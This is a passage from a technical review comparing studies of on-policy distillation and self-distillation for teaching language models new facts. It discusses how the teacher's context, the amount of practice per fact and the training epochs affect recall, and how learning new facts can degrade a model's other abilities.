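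Most of the damage comes from a small number of tokens. With τ raised to 10, the teacher supplied only 2 to 3% of the probability used to sample the text, yet the score rose from .324 to .444. Setting *g* to 0.25 at every position gave almost the same score, .445, but the teacher's share was about ten times as large. In Cho and colleagues' examples, *g* is high on words that could only come from the document and stays low where the answer repeats the question.

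On-policy training also scores better when the student has already been trained on the facts. Cho and colleagues first gave each student next-token training on the teacher's answers, then the usual on-policy training with reverse KL. Qwen scored .373 on both tests after the first stage, and .416 and .407 after the second. Llama, however, gained almost nothing on QASPER from the second stage and fell from .446 to .409 on BioASQ. On-policy training is evidently less harmful to recall when the student can already produce some of the facts, but it still doesn't reliably help.

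### Can on-policy training add facts after all?

Shenfeld and colleagues used on-policy self-distillation with forward KL to teach a model about the disasters of 2025, and it answered 89% of the questions with every detail correct. Zhu, An and colleagues ran the same method on recent news, also with forward KL, but their students learned very little. Forward KL is therefore only part of the reason the first model learned so well.

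| Model | Before training | On-policy self-distillation | Next-token training on the answers | Forward KL on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.50% | 10.25% | 36.75% | 38.00% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.00% | 7.75% | 35.50% | 38.75% |
| Llama 8B | 0.25% | 5.75% | 48.25% | 45.75% |

The learning rate is unlikely to be the reason, since they tried five or six for each model and the best ones helped only slightly. Model size is also unlikely to be the reason, since the lowest score came from a model with 8 billion weights and Shenfeld and colleagues used one with 7 billion.

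The teacher's context is a better candidate explanation, and Shenfeld and colleagues tested it directly. Their student did best when the teacher had both the article and GPT-5's answer, worse when it had only the article, and worst when it had only the answer. Zhu, An and colleagues gave their teacher only the answer. With an article, the teacher can continue many different sentences about an earthquake, including those in which the student has already made a mistake. A short answer gives it much less information. This probably accounts for some of the gap, but the two studies also used different data, so it is unclear how much.

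If answer length were the main obstacle, the news should have been easier, because its answers were short, while Shenfeld and colleagues allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens. The experiments with codes and made-up words show that long answers can make on-policy training fail, but only when the student can guess few of the tokens.

The studies differ most in how much practice the student gets with each fact. Shenfeld and colleagues' training questions and answers were about five times as long as the articles and covered only a few disasters, so the same places, dates and casualty figures must have come up in many questions. In the news experiment, the 400 training questions were about separate items, and the student saw each one four times. Four attempts may be too few for a student that has to generate the right beginning by chance, although they were enough for some learning when the training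 text was the correct answer.

Other results fit this explanation. Training for ten epochs, or passes through the questions, instead of five raised Cho and colleagues' on-policy score for Llama on BioASQ from .256 to .324, while the score from off-policy training on a fixed set of answers hardly changed. In *MixSD* (2026), three Qwen3 models recalled 99 to 100% of a small set of invented facts, such as who employs an imaginary person, after on-policy self-distillation with eight attempts at every question in each pass. But no experiment has varied only the number of questions about each fact while keeping the facts and the teacher's context the same, so the role of practice in the disagreement remains untested.

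Successfully teaching a model new facts can damage its other abilities. In *MixSD*, the smallest model's average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge fell from 56.5% to 5.1% after it learned the invented facts. The largest model, with 8 billion weights, fell from 72.2% to 61.8%.
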